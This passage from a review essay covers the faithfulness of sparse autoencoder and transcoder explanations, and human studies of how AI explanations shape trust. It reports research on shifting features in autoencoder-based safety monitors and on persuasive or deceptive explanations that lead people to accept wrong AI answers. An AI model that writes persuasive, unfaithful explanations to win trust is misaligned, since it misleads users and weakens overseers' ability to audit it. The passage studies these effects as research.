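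The features themselves gained little. The verifier could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 would stay in the top 20, which means a Jaccard index of at least 0.05 to 0.08. For example, suppose the list holds only the top two of three features, whose scores can range over 5–7 for A, 3–6 for B and 2–4 for C. A is certain to stay, because only B can reach A's lowest score of 5. B is not certain to stay, because both A and C can reach B's lowest score of 3. But if C is high only when B is also high, B may never drop out. The other 17 or 18 features may therefore also stay in the top 20, even though the verifier can't guarantee it. The retrained autoencoder also had only 14 active features on average, so its top-20 lists must often have included inactive ones.

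### Did the model change, or only its explanation?

Ladner and Althoff think it reasonable to attribute the low guaranteed overlap to the model, because GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. If the model processes two sentences differently, a faithful explanation should show different features.

The 21% is weak support for this. If two words have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, a trivial change can reverse their order, so a new top prediction doesn't imply a large change inside the model. Nor does an unchanged prediction imply that the features should stay the same. The certified bound doesn't settle the matter either. Let e(h) = SAE(h) − h be the autoencoder's error. When the activations move from h to h′, the reconstruction changes by

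SAE(h′) − SAE(h) = (h′ − h) + (e(h′) − e(h))

The first term is the model's change and the second is the stand-in's. With a bound of δ, the second term can be as large as 2δ in any coordinate, which is about 100 for the retrained autoencoder. The boxes of paraphrases at that layer were typically at most 1.4 wide in any coordinate. Under the certificate, nearly all of the change could therefore come from the stand-in.

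Even perfect reconstruction would not guarantee stable features. GPT-2's autoencoder has 24,576 features for 768 coordinates, so it can represent the same activations in many ways. For example, it could represent the activation (1, 1) as the sum of features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or as a single feature in the direction (1, 1).

Li and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by probing the model's activations for the general topic or tone of a text. After the attacks, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the model's internal representations had not changed substantially. But a probe for harmful requests would still succeed if the model had added "Ethereum" to its representation of the request, so the test shows only that the model still represented the general topic.

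Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that much of the change is systematic. In all 27 autoencoders they tested, adding context or a formatting wrapper to a prompt caused larger recurring shifts than editing its words or punctuation. The features they selected for recurring shifts moved in the same direction on new variants 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features. These shifts also affected a classifier that uses the features to predict whether a prompt is safe. For one Gemma model, the selected features contributed 0.24 on average to the change in the classifier's score, compared with 0.02 for features with similar weights. The shifts therefore matter for monitors built on autoencoders, but they could still come from recurring errors in the autoencoder rather than from the model.

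A more direct test would group real paraphrases by how much they change the model's full distribution over next tokens. If many features disappear even when that distribution hardly changes, a change in output can't explain their loss. Researchers could also add the lost features' directions back into the activations and run the remaining layers. If the output moved back towards its original value, the model was probably using what those features represent. If it didn't move, the features may not have mattered to that output. As with other kinds of patching, researchers would have to check that the added directions don't affect the output through a path the model doesn't normally use.

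### What checking one layer at a time leaves out

Ladner and Althoff build the set for each layer from recorded activations, because following the paraphrases through the whole network would make the verifier's margins too wide to be useful. A guarantee for the whole model would require every possible output of one block to lie inside the next block's set, but for GPT-2 at layer 6, the current sets are about five times too small.

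Separate bounds also don't show what happens when researchers use several stand-ins together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. Each layer then received activations that contained errors from earlier layers, unlike the activations used in training. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts.

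For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can add corrections that make the two models' outputs match exactly, but they note that the models may still use different mechanisms. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows one way the mechanisms can differ. In a small model with a known circuit, the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same behaviour.

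Another kind of guarantee does account for the later layers. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace one layer's activations with their reconstruction and run the rest of the model. They bound the original model's average prediction loss by adding the loss with the reconstruction, the average change the reconstruction causes, and allowances for missing features and sampling error. For Llama 3 8B, later layers were easier to certify, partly because their errors pass through fewer remaining layers. A certificate counts as informative if its bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is a low standard. Because the bound covers an average over ordinary text, the features could still mislead an auditor on a particular request.

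Neither guarantee covers the labels, or ideas that the stand-in has no feature for. Ladner and Althoff warn that a stand-in with too few features may never represent the unsafe idea an auditor is looking for. They suggest a gap that stays large despite retraining may be a sign of this.

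## How misleading explanations affect the people who read them

A misleading explanation does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. Researchers measure this in several ways that are easy to confuse. A reader can find an explanation convincing without trusting the system behind it, or trust the system without making better decisions.

For decisions, the connection is simple arithmetic. Suppose an AI system gives the right answer in a share p of cases. People accept its right answers in a share a of those cases, and they replace its wrong answers with the right one in a share c. Their accuracy is then

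p · a + (1 − p) · c

An explanation that makes people follow the system more often tends to make them more accurate when the system is right and less accurate when it is wrong. If the system is right 70% of the time, a 7-point fall in people's accuracy when it is wrong cancels a 3-point rise when it is right.

Something like this seems to have happened in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026), in which 320 people judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions by the language model GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. Three quarters also saw explanations written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or very persuasive style. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but the explanations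 didn't significantly change the accuracy of people's judgements. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

### Do readers notice that an explanation is wrong?

People can often spot a bad explanation of a photograph because they can see what is in the photograph. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by generating random-looking curves in which a peak in one particular region meant class A and a valley there meant class B. Other peaks and valleys looked much the same, so people needed a heatmap to find the right region. For some participants, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered only part of the region. They set the classifications themselves instead of training a model, so they knew exactly how correct each heatmap was.

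The 200 participants practised on 20 curves, learning the supposed AI's classification after each guess. They then predicted its classification of 20 more curves without feedback. Random guessing would average 50% accuracy on this task. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Heatmap's overlap with the region | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
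| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People learned almost nothing from heatmaps that covered 70% of the region. Someone who already knew the rule could probably have used them, but these participants had to learn the rule from the heatmaps. The comparison between 100% and 85% coverage was inconclusive. Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people, while others stayed near chance.

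Participants also rated the explanations and their own understanding. These ratings correlated with how well participants predicted the AI, but only when the heatmaps were fully correct. A feeling of having understood is therefore a poor way to detect a wrong explanation.

Incorrect explanations can impair people's judgment even after they stop seeing them. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles with an AI's help. Incorrect written explanations made them less accurate during the task and afterwards, when they worked alone. Morrison and colleagues ran a similar study of bird identification, in which incorrect explanations harmed non-experts most.

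### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no information. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used one as a control. In the study, 796 people saw bar charts explaining two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and were asked which model would be more accurate. One model had been trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The New York model was the right choice because all the test listings were from New York.

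Each person made ten such choices using one kind of chart, which showed SHAP scores, the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso), or random numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for models with 19 features and for models with eight more features.

| Chart | 19 features | 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
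| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

With 27 features, people shown random charts seem to have done better than chance, and Dinu and colleagues suggest this is because the screen also showed each model's error on the example. Choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of the ten examples with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, about as often as people with random charts were right. Compared with random charts, SHAP raised accuracy by about 3 points in one case and 9 in the other. With 27 features, people who saw real weights from the linear models did worse than those who saw random charts, perhaps because the weights drew their attention away from the error.

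This experiment measured choices, not trust, so it doesn't show whether people trust a meaningless explanation. Later findings on that question are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites one study in which placebo explanations changed trustworthiness ratings as much as real ones, and another in which they increased trust only when readers thought a person had written them. In the paper's own tests with chess puzzles, people did better after explanations they could act on than after placebos.

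Real explanations don't reliably increase trust either. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), scores on a trust questionnaire rose with every format tested. But in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations lowered trust in a very accurate classifier and made no difference to trust in a very bad one, which people distrusted regardless.

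### A biased bail model that law students trusted

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and the facts they most wanted the model to use were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most wanted.

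They wrote three sets of rules to explain the model, each of which matched its predictions in 97% to 99% of cases. Even a set that left out race could match them this closely, because other features carry much of the same information, as the second thermometer did for the first. Of the original group, 41 students each saw either the model itself or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

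| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two preferred facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two preferred facts | 88% |

With only about ten students per group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but a difference as large as 9% versus 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The students were not careless, since they applied a sensible standard and could not have known from the page that the description was false. The researchers had even warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

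### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Later experiments have tested written explanations instead of lists of rules. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from medicine to law. Each question came with an AI's answer and an explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong, with explanations designed to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what their rating was based on.

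In about 65% of cases, people said they relied on the explanation. Their average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which is not a significant difference. When people relied on their own knowledge instead, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

Trust in misleading and benign explanations was nearly identical only in the first group, although Fan and colleagues' summary doesn't make that distinction. Across all questions, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. People gave their reason after seeing the answer, so someone who recognised a mistake would probably have cited their own knowledge. The mistakes left among the cases based on the explanation would then be mainly unnoticed ones, so some of the near-equality may come from how the researchers divided the cases.

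On easy questions, people trusted right answers more than wrong ones, with average ratings of 4.98 and 3.69. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more, by about 0.2 points. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). A likely reason is that readers can check a calculation on the spot but have to take a medical fact on trust.

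Trust fell by only about 0.2 points over 40 questions, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. The researchers also report that trust dropped to around 2 after people had detected ten misleading explanations in a row. But they counted any rating of 3 or lower as a detection, so these long runs may mostly come from people who give low ratings to everything.

The experiment never showed people wrong answers without explanations, so its results can't show how much of the trust the explanations caused. People also didn't have to make a decision. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that included the missing comparison. In it, 1,192 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Wrong verdicts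 alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines more when they came with explanations.

The explanation therefore had an effect, but a smaller one than the verdict alone. Doing well on a test of careful thinking gave no significant protection. People who said they knew a lot about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline with a misleading explanation.

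The researchers repeated the procedure with trivia, and one of their examples shows how hard this kind of checking is. They list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and label an explanation about matte black paint as honest. They label the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although it is correct.

### Explanations that language models give of their own answers

In these experiments, the researchers chose the answer and had a language model justify it. In ordinary use, the model produces both the answer and the explanation, and readers easily assume the explanation describes how the model reached the answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call these texts self-explanations and judge them highly plausible but "questionably faithful".

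To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change something that should affect the model's output if the explanation is correct. For example, if a model rates a film review as positive and cites the word "delightful", they delete the word and see whether the rating changes. They can also add something that shouldn't matter, such as a remark that the user expects answer B. If the model switches to B because of the remark but cites only reasons related to the subject, its explanation omits a cause.

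Such tests are harder to interpret for language models than for image classifiers. A language model can answer the same question differently each time. If it rates a review as positive in 80% of runs, two runs on the same text will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a single comparison before and after a deletion proves little. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change the answer. And models sometimes still predict a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.

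Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that the existing tests don't suit self-explanations. That seems too strong, because researchers can deal with the first two problems by repeating each run many times and by also deleting words the explanation doesn't mention. The third is harder because if the rating stays positive without "delightful", the explanation may be wrong, or the model may have used that word along with others that were each enough for a positive rating, as in the network with two copies of its input. Adding an irrelevant remark avoids this ambiguity, because if the answer reliably changes, the remark had an effect.

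Self-explanations can also be wrong about the world. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models choose settings for two technical tasks and explain why their choices should work. In the first task, optimising compiled programs, the models could observe little of what determined the result, and their choices often worked for reasons other than those they gave. In the second, tuning a learning algorithm, they could observe more, and they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. The rate of success was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanation in the first task and 30 points lower in the second. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have told from the text which kind of failure had occurred. The size of these gaps is uncertain because the study covered only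 two tasks and had a wide margin of error.

Fluency makes an explanation more plausible but not more faithful, because of how developers train and evaluate models. Training rewards answers that people find coherent and helpful, which they can judge from the text alone. They can't tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful, so their approval doesn't reward faithfulness. Models also tend to agree with their users, and people more readily accept reasons that fit what they already believe. Many evaluations compare self-explanations with human-written explanations, which a model can imitate regardless of how it reached its answer.

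Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. This may also be too sweeping. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained add-ons that got models to describe behaviours the researchers had planted. Some information about that process can therefore reach the text after suitable training, but models produce ordinary self-explanations without that training.

They suggest reading a self-explanation as an argument to evaluate instead of a report on the model. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with this advice. A valid proof shows that its conclusion is true even if the model reached that conclusion some other way. Faithfulness matters when the reader is asking about the model, such as whether it used an applicant's sex, but much less when the reader only wants to know whether the answer is right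 and can check the argument.

### When explanations helped people catch mistakes

The clearest evidence that explanations can help comes from a task of this kind. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave each of 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Each student saw these answers either alone or with one kind of additional information.

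| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only been persuasive, students should have corrected fewer wrong answers. This group was the only one to score above 60%, the accuracy students would have got by always accepting the AI's answer, but it still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper prints the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The evidence is clearer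 for better accuracy than for catching more mistakes.

The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In a study of 27 students, accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw an explanation as well. The explanation still raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. In a second study, of 100 students, those who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

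Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal task better than a visual one. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. For the puzzles, the reader first has to translate the words back into shapes. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also stresses the importance of explanations that readers can use to verify the AI's answer, and holds that explanations rarely let people and AI do better together than either would alone. The written explanations for the two tasks also came from different models and may have differed in quality.

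Relevant knowledge also helps by giving readers something to check the explanation against. In the bird study, wrong explanations harmed experts less than non-experts. In the 2026 trust experiment, people with a master's degree trusted wrong answers 0.59 points less than right ones, compared with 0.19 points less for people with the least formal education. But the headline experiment found that people who feel knowledgeable are not necessarily able to check an explanation. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), some people who felt confident about a topic dismissed or overlooked the explanations.

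A logical flaw in an explanation can also help people notice that the answer is wrong. Danry and colleagues compared logically valid explanations, which would prove the verdict if true, with invalid ones. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the misleading explanation was invalid. Such flaws can't help people spot a false explanation that is logically valid.

Being able to question the model may help more. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore the bail model by asking for different explanations, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to settle whether questioning helps, and race was an obvious thing to ask about. A reader who didn't think of it would have got no warning, as with shortcuts that nobody suspects, and a company that supplies its own explanations may not allow such questions.
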